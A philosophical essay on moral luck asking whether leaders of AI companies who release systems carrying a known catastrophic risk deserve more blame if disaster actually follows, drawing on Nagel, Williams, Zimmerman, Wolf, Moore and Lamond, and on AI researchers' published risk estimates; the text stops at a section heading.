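# Moral luck and the judgment of those who build transformative AI

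## Whether blame for building AI should wait on the outcome

Moral luck exists if it is ever correct to judge people morally for things that depend on factors beyond their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the problem its modern form in papers first published in 1976. Most stock examples since then have been small in scale, such as a driver who skipped a brake check or a gunman who missed. The problem also applies to the people who build transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of them say publicly that it could kill everyone. If they deserve blame for running that risk, do they deserve it already, or does the amount depend on the outcome?

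Suppose two companies have each built such a system. Their leaders have read the same evidence, have the same mixture of motives, and have taken the same precautions. Both groups put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and both release their systems. The first company's system works as its makers hoped, while the second company's kills a great many people, though not everyone. Are the second company's leaders more to blame, even though they did, knew and wanted the same things as the first company's leaders up to the moment of release?

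Whether blame should wait on the outcome matters even if no catastrophe ever comes. Suppose two companies each release a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that exactly one release ends in catastrophe is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, and the chance that neither does is about 90%. Most companies that take a risk of this size will therefore cause no catastrophe, and anyone who waits for the outcome before assigning any blame will usually blame nobody. But if twenty companies each independently take the same risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%.

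### What builders said about the risk in 2026

The 5% is invented, and it is lower than some of the estimates that AI builders gave in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining (the first stage of training a language model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of that risk above 10% within the next decade. He also said that current models are no extinction threat, and that Anthropic was trying its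 best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave a higher estimate of about a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence, according to the science magazine Nautilus. He added that he did not expect the figure to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before the outcome is known. That second remark may matter more for the question of blame, because if he is right, nobody will have a settled probability by which to judge the builders until then.

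Coxon's complaint closely resembles the two-company example. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about pressure to cut corners later. He therefore objected mainly to entering the gamble at all. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well and went ahead because they did not expect anyone else to act responsibly. People who go ahead knowing the stakes cannot plead ignorance, though they may still have a justification.

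The warnings grew sharper in the autumn. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Inc. Russia notes that he calls these figures subjective. In November, speaking in a personal capacity, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months, or that someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) sets that statement beside one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027. The article calls the six-month scenario an outlier even among people who fear extinction from AI, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years off. Also in November, Alexandr Wang,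 Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

Many people reject such estimates of "p(doom)," insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, regards any figure as a wild guess and thinks that catastrophe from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust," according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10–20% himself but says anybody who offers such a number is just reporting a gut feeling. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's percentage sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise treats the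 habit as making up a number. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein goes further and denies that superintelligence is coming.

These critics are right that the numbers are guesses. The numbers also concern different things, so nobody should average them. Hubinger and Irving mean the death of all humans, while Christiano means loss of control. Their estimates cover periods from one year to ten or more and concern the whole field, whereas the example concerns one release by one company. But blame depends first on what the builders believed when they acted, and a guess can be a sincere belief. Someone who thinks the work has a one in ten chance of ending in everyone's death, and carries on with it, has something to justify even if that number is a gut estimate. A builder who sincerely shares LeCun's view has to answer instead for whether they formed it carefully.

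### The control principle

The natural argument for judging the two companies alike starts from the control principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it was under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) derives a corollary: when two people differ only in ways that neither of them controlled, they deserve the same moral assessment. This corollary fits the two companies exactly.

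Both claims draw support from ordinary cases. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, your urge to blame her mostly disappears. Similarly, two drivers might obey every rule of the road and take every precaution, but a dog runs in front of one car and is killed. The drivers may well feel differently afterward, but few people would think worse of the one who hit the dog.

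Other ordinary cases suggest the opposite. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a drunk man whose car swerves onto the sidewalk. If the sidewalk is empty, he has committed a fairly minor offence, and he and others will reproach him mildly. If there are pedestrians on it, he is to blame for their deaths and probably faces a charge of manslaughter. He is equally reckless in both cases, and he had no control over who was out walking. Some philosophers attribute the difference in reaction to confusion, while others accept that results change what a person deserves. Nagel thought the problem has, in a sense, no solution. He argued that the control principle can't simply be dropped as a generalisation refuted by counterexamples, because whenever people notice another way in which someone lacked control, the principle seems right about that case too.

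Even on Nagel's view, much of the judgment can be worked out before the outcome is known. He grants that in choices under uncertainty, such as launching a revolution, one kind of assessment is possible at the time and another has to await the result. But he also points out that anyone can work out the later verdict beforehand, in conditional form. A parent who has left the bath running with the baby in it knows, while still on the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and were careless if not. Outsiders could do the same for the two companies before either release, writing down one verdict in case the system works and another in case it kills people, and would then have to wait only to learn which one applies.

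### Four kinds of luck

Nagel identified four kinds of moral luck, including luck in results. He named only one of them himself, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* credits Michael Zimmerman and Daniel Statman with the standard names for the other three.

*Resultant luck* is luck in how an action turns out. The drunk driver who meets an empty sidewalk is one example, and the two companies are another.

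*Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is a Nazi concentration camp officer who might have lived without hurting anyone if the Nazis had never taken over Germany. Another man, who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930, might have become such an officer if he had stayed.

*Constitutive luck* is luck in one's temperament and capacities. A coward who runs away instead of saving his child acts on a trait he may have done nothing to acquire.

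*Causal luck* is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If a driver's decision to take the car keys follows from a chain of causes that began before his birth, he did not control the earliest causes. This is the problem of free will. Some philosophers think the category is redundant because luck in circumstances and constitution already covers everything that shapes a choice.

All four kinds of luck affect the people who build AI. Anthropic's researchers are in a race with rivals they distrust, a circumstance none of them created alone, and a dentist of the same character will never have to decide whether to release a dangerous system. Resultant luck is still the main issue, because the example holds the other three kinds fixed. The two sets of leaders face the same situation with the same motives, so any difference in what they deserve must come from the result.

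Another reason to distinguish the kinds of luck is that if lack of control always cancels blame, it cancels blame for results, then for choices that depended on circumstances, and then for character, until, as Nagel saw, the area of legitimate judgment shrinks to a point. Neither company's leaders would then deserve any blame, and there would be nothing to compare. To compare them, we have to assume that people can be blameworthy for risks they knowingly run, despite the luck in their upbringing and circumstances. The open question is whether the result adds anything to that blame.

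### Five judgments about the two companies

Blame is easily confused with other judgments. At least five judgments are relevant here: that the result was bad, that the act was wrong, that the builders have bad characters, that they owe repair, and that they are blameworthy. The control principle is far more plausible for some of these than for others.

The result is the simplest thing to judge. Mass death is just as bad when an earthquake causes it as when a company does. Only the second company's release had a bad result. Nagel distinguishes judging a result from blaming someone, which means judging the person and not only saying that what happened was bad. Someone who firmly believes in the control principle can consistently say that the second release turned out terribly and the first turned out well.

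Whether the release was wrong depends on what "the right choice" means. In the evidence-relative sense, it is the best choice given the evidence available. The companies had the same evidence and the same options, so in this sense either both chose rightly or both chose wrongly. In the fact-relative sense, the right choice is the best one given all the facts, including facts that nobody could have known. The second company chose wrongly in that sense, while the first may have chosen rightly. Neither company could have used the fact-relative standard when it made its decision. Nagel lets results count, but he also holds that some things are "so risky, that no results can make them all right." If a 5% chance of mass death is one of them, the first company also did wrong, despite its success.

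Judgments of *character* should be the same for both sets of leaders, since the example gives them the same motives. Outside the example, people have to infer motives from signs, some of which are available long before any outcome. Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before his stock would have vested. Drake Thomas, who works on risk at the company, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Coxon's decision is stronger evidence than Thomas's statement because Coxon actually gave something up.

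The duty of *repair* depends on the outcome. Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander shares and which includes a wish to make amends. Most people would think less of him if he said only that it was terrible and that he had done all he could. If even a faultless driver has reason to make amends, the leaders of the second company certainly do. Whether or not they are more blameworthy than the first company's leaders, they owe the survivors something that the first company's leaders owe to nobody. Tort law in the United States similarly treats a negligent person who harms someone differently from one who harms no one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appealed to this kind of duty in September 2026 when he argued, as the Cyprus Mail reports, that labs have a strong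 incentive to prevent harm because they face significant liability if their models cause it. Such liability requires surviving claimants and a company able to pay them, and the catastrophe that Hubinger and Irving have in mind would leave neither.

That leaves *blameworthiness*, or deserving blame. Someone can act wrongly without being blameworthy if they have a full excuse, such as being unable to know the relevant facts. The leaders of the two companies have no such excuse, because they knew about the 5% risk. So if releasing at those odds was wrong on the evidence, both sets of leaders are blameworthy to some extent, even though the first company was lucky.

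But "more to blame" can mean either to blame for more things or deserving of more blame. Zimmerman calls the first the scope of a person's responsibility and the second its degree. The scope plainly differs between the companies, as many opponents of moral luck readily accept, because only the second company's leaders are to blame for deaths. Philosophers disagree about the degree. Some hold that leaders who took the same gamble on the same evidence must deserve the same amount of blame. Others hold that a person who is to blame for thousands of deaths deserves more blame, for that very reason, than a person who is to blame only for having risked them.

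## The case that results cannot change how blameworthy someone is

Opponents of moral luck think that the leaders of both companies deserve exactly the same amount of blame. Their main argument runs as follows.

1. It is right to judge people morally for something only to the extent that it was under their control.
2. So it is wrong to judge two people differently if everything that separates them was outside their control.
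3. Up to the moment of release, the two groups of leaders knew, wanted and did the same things.
4. After that moment, neither group controlled whether its system would kill people.
5. So neither group is more blameworthy than the other.

The third step just describes the example. The fourth holds because both companies' leaders controlled whether to run a 5% risk but not how it came out. The second company's leaders could have prevented every death by not releasing their system, but the first company's leaders had the same option and also turned it down. It also doesn't matter that 5% is a small chance. Enoch and Marmor point out in *The Case Against Moral Luck* that luck in this debate covers anything outside a person's control, however probable it was. At 60%, the deaths would still be a matter of luck in this sense, although both groups would deserve far more blame for going ahead.

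The argument therefore depends mostly on the control principle. Enoch and Marmor do not try to prove it. They think it has so much intuitive support that only very strong reasons could justify giving it up, and they argue that nobody has supplied any. Someone who feels just as sure that the drunk driver who kills is worse than the one who gets home can reply that intuition supports both sides. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether opponents of moral luck can explain that reaction without conceding that results affect blameworthiness.

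The idea behind the principle is much older than the debate. Kant wrote that a good will is good only because of its willing, whatever it accomplishes. Even if bad fortune left it unable to achieve anything, "like a jewel, it would still shine by itself." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes this passage, also quotes Adam Smith's claim that all just praise or blame for an action must ultimately belong to the intention behind it. Smith noticed, though, that in practice people's judgments often depend on results. Williams attacked Kant's view but wrote, in a passage that Information Philosopher reproduces, that it "has an ultimate form of justice at its heart." On Kant's view, everyone has the same capacity to act morally, whatever their luck in birth and upbringing.

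Kant said that a good will uses every means in its control and is not a mere wish. A company that sincerely hopes its system is safe, but skips a test it could easily have run, does not have a good will in this sense, however well the release goes. Neither company in the example intended to kill anyone, so any fault lay in their willingness to expose other people to a 5% chance of catastrophe, and both were equally willing.

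### Responsible for more, but equally to blame

Zimmerman accepts that the second company's leaders have a greater scope of responsibility. But he thinks their degree of responsibility is the same, and that the control principle applies only to the degree. In one of his examples, George shoots Henry dead, while Georg shoots at Henrik in the same way but by luck fails to kill him. George is responsible for a death and Georg isn't, but they are equally blameworthy.

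One objection is that being responsible for more deaths means being more to blame, since a man who murders ten people is usually worse than a man who murders one. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, considers the same objection about two truck drivers who have neglected their brakes equally. Both deserve blame for reckless driving, but one also ran over a child, so it seems that he deserves blame for that as well. She replies that this is a linguistic trick. Nobody denies that one driver did something the other didn't, but events outside their control entirely explain the difference. The two sides disagree about whether such a difference can affect blame, so pointing to it does not support either of them.

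Enoch and Marmor add that "he did something worse" has two meanings. It may mean only that the whole event was worse, which is true but doesn't involve blame, or that he is more blameworthy, which needs an argument. They also point out that causing something terrible isn't enough to make a person morally responsible for it. If a drunk driver kills someone who was about to discover a cure for AIDS, we would hesitate to hold the driver responsible for the millions of deaths the cure would have prevented. They concede less than Zimmerman, since they think that even calling the driver morally responsible for a killing, and not just for reckless driving, assumes that moral luck exists.

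The comparison with murder also gives the objection limited support. A man who sets out to murder ten people chooses a greater harm than a man who sets out to murder one, whereas the two companies made the same choice. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people. Both companies imposed a 5% chance of that, or 50,000 expected deaths (0.05 × 1,000,000). Now add a third company that takes the same precautions and hopes for the same benefits, but releases a system with a 5% chance of killing ten million. It gets lucky and kills nobody. If blame depends on the risk that people knowingly run, the third company's leaders are more blameworthy than the second's, even though the second company killed a million people. Opponents of moral luck should accept this conclusion, and those who can't may not really believe that results make no difference.

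Zimmerman applies the control principle to much more than results. Suppose Georg never fired because he was deaf and didn't hear the insults that would have provoked him, but he would freely have killed Henrik if he had heard them. According to Zimmerman, Georg is just as responsible as George, even though there is nothing he is responsible for. On this view, if the head of a laboratory would freely have taken the same gamble as the two companies' leaders, but never had enough computing power to build a dangerous system, she would be as blameworthy as they are.

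Zimmerman's view is hard to believe. Almost everyone would do something terrible in some circumstances, and he accepts that people are therefore blameworthy in ways they have never imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from the philosopher Nathan Hanna. A woman called Jenny grew up in an isolated utopia, so she never developed the traits that help people resist tyranny. She would collaborate under a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna thinks she is less culpable than someone who actually collaborated. Other critics doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would freely have done.

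Opponents of resultant luck can avoid this conclusion if they have a reason to treat luck in results differently from luck in circumstances. The control principle alone doesn't provide one, because nobody fully controls their results or their circumstances.

### The coach and the final shot

One possible reason comes from the way people judge rational choices. *Playing the Hand You're Dealt* (Enoch 2019), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a basketball coach who has to decide who will take the last shot in a tied game. Suppose that one player makes 60% of such shots and the next best makes 50%. If nothing else separates them, she should pick the first player, and that remains the rational choice even if the player misses. The coach's circumstances are a matter of luck and affect which choices are good, but the final score doesn't change how well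 she chose.

At the least, this shows that people can evaluate a choice while ignoring its result, and that they already do so in one part of life. Enoch then argues that we have reason to care about moral judgments of the same kind. We judge people partly to predict how they will behave, and the quality of someone's last choice is a better guide to their next one than its result is. If we already know that the leaders of both companies took the same 5% gamble, the first company's success gives us no further reason to trust its leaders with the next system.

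Critics can reply that people also judge skill by results. A coach whose picks keep missing will probably lose her job, and few fans will check the percentages first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes evidence that people often do predict from past results, rationally or not. It also notes that other theorists who start from the purpose of blame reach different verdicts about results. The reply has some force, since results can be evidence of skill or fault when nobody saw the choice clearly. But it doesn't show that the result matters once we know everything relevant about the choice, as we do in the two-company example.

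Two other objections are stronger. Williams argued that the rationality of some choices isn't settled when someone makes them, which his case of an artist who abandons his family is meant to show. One could also accept everything about the coach but doubt the parallel with morality. A missed shot disappoints people but doesn't wrong them, whereas a catastrophe has victims, and those who believe in resultant luck usually think that what happened to the victims adds to the blame. Enoch shows that it makes sense to judge a choice independently of its result, but to show that blame should work this way, he also needs the claim about what blame is for.

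### Two assassins and a blackout

In 2024, Matt Talbert gave an argument that doesn't rely on the control principle. It starts from cases by Sara Bernstein, who thinks people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they contributed to it. In one case, two assassins shoot a victim, and either shot alone would have killed him. In the other, two assassins shoot a hardier victim, who dies only because both shots hit him. In which case did each assassin contribute more?

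The answer depends on what causation is. On a *productive* theory, a cause transfers energy to its effect. Each assassin contributed more in the first case, because each supplied enough energy to kill, while each assassin in the second case supplied only part of what was needed. On a *counterfactual* theory, an assassin's contribution depends on whether the victim would have died anyway. Each assassin contributed more in the second case, because the hardy victim would have lived if either one had stayed at home, while the first victim would still have died.

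Talbert thinks it would be very odd if we had to settle this before knowing how much to blame the assassins. Suppose you know exactly what each of them wanted and intended, and then you switch from one theory of causation to the other after reading a book. You may change your mind about who contributed more to the death, but you have learned nothing that should make you more or less indignant at anyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, a person's causal contribution to a result therefore doesn't affect how blameworthy they are. A result could affect their blameworthiness only through their causal connection with it, so the result doesn't affect it either.

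Suppose two AI companies release systems that malfunction in the same week, and a continent loses its electricity for months. In one version, either malfunction alone would have brought down the grid. In the other, it took both. The leaders' beliefs, motives and precautions are identical in both versions, and neither company knew about the other's flaw. Engineers need a year to work out which version happened. Their report might reasonably affect how the companies share the cost of compensation. But it would be strange to wait for it before judging how reckless the leaders were, and stranger still if that judgment required a theory of causation to interpret the report.

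Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio take the opposite view of such cases, holding that the number of other people involved, which is usually outside anyone's control, can change how responsible each person is. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button that would kill the victim by itself, and she expects readers to agree that the large number reduces each assassin's responsibility. Sartorio finds that a person's responsibility shrinks in the reverse case, where an explosion happens only if everybody presses a button. Both views have some appeal when many laboratories contribute to a technology. A company that supplied one of a thousand necessary parts does seem less responsible than one that built the whole system.

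Talbert would reply that grounds for blame can't be divided among people, even if causes perhaps can. In his view, blame responds to a failure to show other people proper regard, and ten people who each knowingly endanger a city don't each show it a tenth of the disrespect that one person acting alone would. Because he bases blame on the motives and intentions people actually have, he can also avoid Zimmerman's conclusion about people who would have done terrible things.

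But the case of the two assassins threatens only some versions of resultant luck. It is a good objection to Bernstein's claim that responsibility is proportional to contribution. But someone might believe that killing a person makes you more blameworthy than trying and failing, without believing that a killer's blame depends on how much they contributed to the death. All four assassins helped to kill someone, so on that view too they might be equally blameworthy.

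Talbert has a harder case for this opponent. Billy secretly replaces the water in a traveller's canteen with a poison that kills by dehydration. Suzy, who also wants the traveller dead, steals the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Suzy deprived him only of something that would have killed him. If the poison would have worked sooner, she merely delayed his death, so perhaps she didn't cause it. If it would have worked more slowly, she hastened his death and looks much more like its cause. Her blameworthiness doesn't seem to depend on which poison Billy happened to buy, even though that may determine whether she caused the death at all. A determined defender of resultant luck could still say that it does, or that strange cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

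### What remains for the unlucky

Even if both companies' leaders are equally blameworthy, that doesn't settle how blameworthy they are. Wolf raises this question about her two truck drivers. The driver who killed the child has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and feels a need to do something for the family. The other reads about the accident in the newspaper, has his brakes fixed and drives to work. It doesn't seem right that both should feel like the first driver, both like the second, or both something in between. We would be appalled if the first driver responded like the second, and we would worry about the second driver's mental health if he responded like the first.

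One way to explain this is to distinguish guilt from agent-regret, which Williams's faultless lorry driver feels though he has nothing to feel guilty about. The first truck driver has reason to feel both and the second only guilt, so they can be equally blameworthy even though they rightly feel very different.

Some philosophers think that agent-regret is largely doubt about one's own fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Rosebury argued that a driver who hits a child can almost never be certain that he did everything possible to avoid it, since perhaps he could have driven a little more slowly or noticed the child earlier. Enoch and Marmor test this idea with a case that removes the doubt. You face two handles and can pull only one. A hundred people will die unless you pull the correct one, and you can't tell which it is. You guess wrong, and they all die. Enoch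 and Marmor think it would be irrational to reproach yourself, which suggests that doubt about fault explains at least part of the regret in ordinary accidents.

Wolf explains more fully what would be wrong with a driver who felt nothing special. She imagines him admitting that he should have checked his brakes, but adding that thousands of people are just as negligent and that he is no more a murderer than they are. He may be right about how blameworthy he is, but she is troubled that he treats the child's death as having little to do with him. She says he lacks a virtue, one without a name, of taking more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than an impartial observer would assign. People show it when they offer to pay for a vase they broke, even if it's unclear whether they were at fault. The head of an agency may show it by taking the blame for harm caused by its practices.

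The second company's leaders could respond like Wolf's detached driver and say, correctly, that the first company ran the same risk and that only chance separates them. On Wolf's view, this would assess their blame accurately but be a terrible response to the deaths. She thinks the driver's friends should comfort him by emphasising how small his fault was, which seems right for a missed brake inspection. But if releasing a system at a 5% risk of mass death was seriously wrong, nobody could honestly offer the company's leaders the same comfort, however unlucky they were.

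### Geoffrey Hinton's regret

Hinton has described his own feelings about building AI in similar terms. Fortune reported on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google and regretted his life's work, which includes research on neural networks that made systems like ChatGPT possible. The Daily Beast quotes him telling the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He also said that year that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away (Popular Science, *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*).

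Hinton has since been more precise. In December 2024, he said that he felt no "guilty regret," the kind people feel when they knew at the time that they shouldn't be doing something. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he would do the same again in the same circumstances but wished he had thought about safety earlier. Sun (2025) reports that he repeated the distinction a year later and explained that he hadn't been very aware of the risks. In a later BBC interview, covered in The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’*, he said it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something that is now so dangerous, but he stood by his decisions. In autumn 2026, he told the *Guardian* that people might have been better off never developing AI, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*.

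Hinton offers two defences of unequal strength. The first is that he didn't foresee the danger. If that's true, and he wasn't careless in failing to foresee it, he isn't blameworthy for the risk, whatever AI goes on to do. His wish that he had thought about safety earlier leaves open whether he was careless. The second defence, that somebody else would have done it, is like an assassin's claim that the other shot would have been enough. If Talbert is right, learning afterward that this was true can't reduce anyone's blame. It could matter only if the person believed it beforehand and had good grounds to think that stopping would achieve nothing. The leaders in the example can't use the first defence, because they knew about the 5% risk.

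His regret is not quite Williams's agent-regret either, because the lorry driver has already killed someone and the catastrophe Hinton fears has not happened. It is closer to what Wolf has in mind, since Hinton denies that he was at fault but still treats the danger as his concern. He says he feels a duty to use his reputation to warn people, in a documentary described by Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

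### Whether the unlucky are only supposed to feel worse

Darren Domsky and Michael Moore both think this account of regret leaves something out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Domsky objects that we judge the driver who kills a child to be more blameworthy than the lucky driver, as well as wanting him to feel worse. Even if the second company's leaders felt all the agent-regret anyone could ask for, apologised to every survivor and gave away their fortunes, many people would still blame them more than they blame the first company's leaders.

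Opponents of moral luck accept that people often react like this, but they think other factors explain it. Wolf points out that we seldom hear about negligence that harms nobody, and that grief and anger make people want someone to blame. We would probably blame a landlady who bribed an inspector more harshly if her building burned down with tenants inside than if another inspector caught the violation in time. The law may also mislead us. Enoch and Marmor observe that a state can have reasons, including deterrence and the cost of punishment, to punish two equally blameworthy people differently, and we can easily mistake this for a difference in what they deserve. Whether people still blame the unlucky more once they know the fault was equal is partly an empirical question. Kneer and Machery's experiments suggest that most people do not when they compare the cases side by side.

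Moore's objection, which doesn't depend on what most people think, is that once we admit the unlucky driver *should* blame himself more, we no longer have a good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. The best explanation of why he should feel guiltier, Moore argues, is that he has more to feel guilty about. Enoch and Marmor can answer part of this, because agent-regret is compatible with having done nothing wrong and so can't be a reliable measure of blame. But Moore is talking about guilt, and it is harder to say that a negligent driver should feel more regret while his guilt stays the same.

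Wolf finds that separation too neat. She thinks that when a faulty action causes harm, guilt and agent-regret merge into a single feeling, and that no principle specifies exactly how much guilt a given amount of blameworthiness calls for. One driver can therefore blame himself more than another driver blames himself, without believing that he deserves more blame. This explanation works best when the drivers' feelings differ modestly. She admits that the range of appropriate guilt for one negligent act isn't wide enough to include both drivers' reactions, so agent-regret has to explain the rest. For the two companies, agent-regret would have to explain the whole difference between remorse over a reckless decision and remorse over a million deaths.

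## The case that results do change how blameworthy someone is

Moore's point about guilt is part of a broader argument that results affect blameworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from three facts about how people react. They resent someone who succeeds in causing harm more than someone who doesn't. They feel guiltier when they have caused harm. And when they face a decision, they feel that its consequences affect the moral quality of their choice. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

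*Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy* (Hill 2022) discusses a case by Roger Crisp that shows the first two reactions. Linda and Ulla both unknowingly carry the coronavirus, and each breaks a lockdown to visit her father in a care home. Linda infects nobody, but Ulla infects her father, and the virus spreads and kills several people. The families of the dead will surely resent Ulla more than Linda, and Ulla will probably feel much guiltier. Neither woman wanted to hurt anyone, but both knew the danger, so they resemble AI builders more than the assassins in much of this literature do.

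Moore's third fact is the easiest to explain without moral luck. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system can only consider what might happen. A 5% chance of mass death is a reason against the release, and both companies had that reason. Caring about possible consequences when deciding doesn't show that the actual ones change what anyone deserves.

Resentment has several rival explanations. For example, observers may take the harm as evidence of greater carelessness. Henning Jensen gave a more practical explanation. He argued that two negligent drivers may be equally culpable, but everyone takes some risks, and nobody could meet the standard if people blamed each other fully for all of them. That is a good reason to go easy on a lucky driver with bad brakes, but it gives little support for leniency toward the first company's leaders, because hardly anyone runs a 5% risk of mass death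 in daily life.

Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, agrees with Moore's conclusion but thinks the argument from guilt does not support it. Feeling guiltier shows that you are more blameworthy only if the extra guilt is appropriate, and it is appropriate only if you are more blameworthy, which is what Moore wanted to prove. Moore's answer was that we can trust an emotion if it is virtuous to feel it. Gardner replies that we need to know whether the thought behind an emotion is true before we can call the emotion virtuous, since there is no moral virtue in being angry at someone who has done nothing to deserve it. Gardner, who grew up in Glasgow in the 1970s, says he might still feel uneasy at the sight of two men embracing, though he believes there is nothing wrong with it.

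This objection defeats any version of the argument that assumes the extra guilt is appropriate. It is weaker if Moore treats the feeling as evidence and asks what best explains it, since that doesn't assume an answer. But he then has to show that his explanation is better than the others, and for these three reactions it isn't clearly better.

### Would a catastrophe be a freak result?

Moore also attacks the control principle directly. He says that people who talk about luck in moral contexts usually mean that something was freakish, or far from "some moral baseline of the normal." Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way, but an extraordinary gust of wind blows one bullet off course. The gunman who hits his target isn't lucky in the ordinary sense, although he had no control over the wind. Moore concludes that morality should ignore freakish luck, but that a killer whose shot goes as planned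 has all the control that responsibility requires.

Lamond argues in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* that even if we aren't responsible for things we have no control over, we can still be responsible for things we control only partly. A gun might jam or the victim might move, but the killer could have chosen not to fire, and then nobody would have died.

On Moore's account, an AI catastrophe would probably not be a freak result if its makers had given it a 5% or 10% chance. A twenty-sided die shows a one on 5% of rolls, and nobody calls that freakish. A catastrophe could still be freakish because of how it happened. If the system worked safely but a meteorite hit the data centre and the wreckage poisoned a city's water, the company's work would have contributed to the deaths, but the danger of meteorites wasn't what made the release reckless. The result would not be freakish if the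 company's leaders had feared losing control of their system and then lost control of it.

Other accounts of luck give a different answer. Neil Levy thinks that luck requires a significant result, a lack of control over it, and a "modal condition", which is roughly that things could easily have gone otherwise. A catastrophe that had a 5% chance of happening probably meets these conditions, since the release would most likely have been harmless. If so, the second company's leaders would have had bad luck after all.

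It would be strange if the leaders' blameworthiness depended on the best definition of "luck". Hartman argues in *Accepting Moral Luck* that the puzzle would remain even if nobody could define the word. Moore may be right that freakish results don't count, but the leaders still had no control over whether the 5% chance came up.

### Accepting the gamble

A better argument for judging builders by results starts from the fact that they chose to gamble. Michael Otsuka would replace the control principle with the weaker principle that people can be blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. If they gave up that chance, how much blame they deserve can depend on what happens next. A careful driver who kills a dog isn't blameworthy. But Otsuka thinks a reckless driver who kills a dog is more blameworthy than one who gets home safely, because the dog's owner could reasonably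 resent him more. The leaders of both companies could have avoided all blame by not releasing their systems.

Lamond makes a similar argument. Suppose that releasing a system at these odds is wrong because it might kill people, and that killing them is a more serious wrong than risking it. Suppose also that the leaders know this and release the system anyway, without justification or excuse. They have then knowingly accepted a chance of committing the more serious wrong, so they are more blameworthy if it happens. They can't complain that the extra blame is just a matter of luck, because they chose to take the risk and knew what could happen.

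Lamond also finds it odd that, on the opposing view, the leaders could console themselves before the release that they would be no more to blame if people died. But his own view also offers them some comfort, since they could tell themselves that they have a 95% chance of deserving less blame. If results make no difference, they deserve full blame as soon as they release the system, and a good result won't reduce it.

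The step from a more serious wrong to greater blame is the most doubtful. Lamond is responding to Andrew Simester, a theorist of criminal law, who accepts that a reckless killer is culpable for something worse than endangering life. But Simester thinks the *amount* of blame depends only on how badly the person responded to the reasons against acting, which is settled when they act. Lamond shows that someone who accepts most of Simester's theory can still let results add to blame, but not that they must. He also rejects the argument that the killer committed two wrongs, endangering and killing, while a reckless person who luckily kills no one committed only one, because he thinks it counts the same act against the same victim twice.

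In a case by Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, a gang straps a kidnapped man in front of a rifle loaded with nineteen blanks and one live round. Twenty initiates, who don't know each other, each pull the trigger once, so each has a 5% chance of firing the live round. The man dies, and nobody can tell who fired it. Alexander and Ferzan think all twenty are equally blameworthy. Lamond can agree and still hold that results affect blameworthiness, because all twenty joined in something that was certain to kill, and nobody knows whose shot did it. Neither is true of AI companies that take separate risks. If each initiate had a separate rifle and a separate victim, and one victim died, people would probably disagree just as they do about the two companies.

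Results also seem to affect how much praise someone deserves. Lamond imagines Diane, who gives a charity a painting valued at $5,000 that she reasonably believes might be worth $50,000. She seems to deserve more praise if it sells for $50,000 than if it sells for $5,000. Similarly, AI builders might expect credit if their systems cure diseases, though the cures would depend partly on luck. If they deserve extra praise for good results that they hoped for but didn't fully control, they would seem to deserve extra blame for bad results that they foresaw. Opponents of moral luck can consistently reject both the extra praise and the extra blame.

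### The researcher who never got an offer

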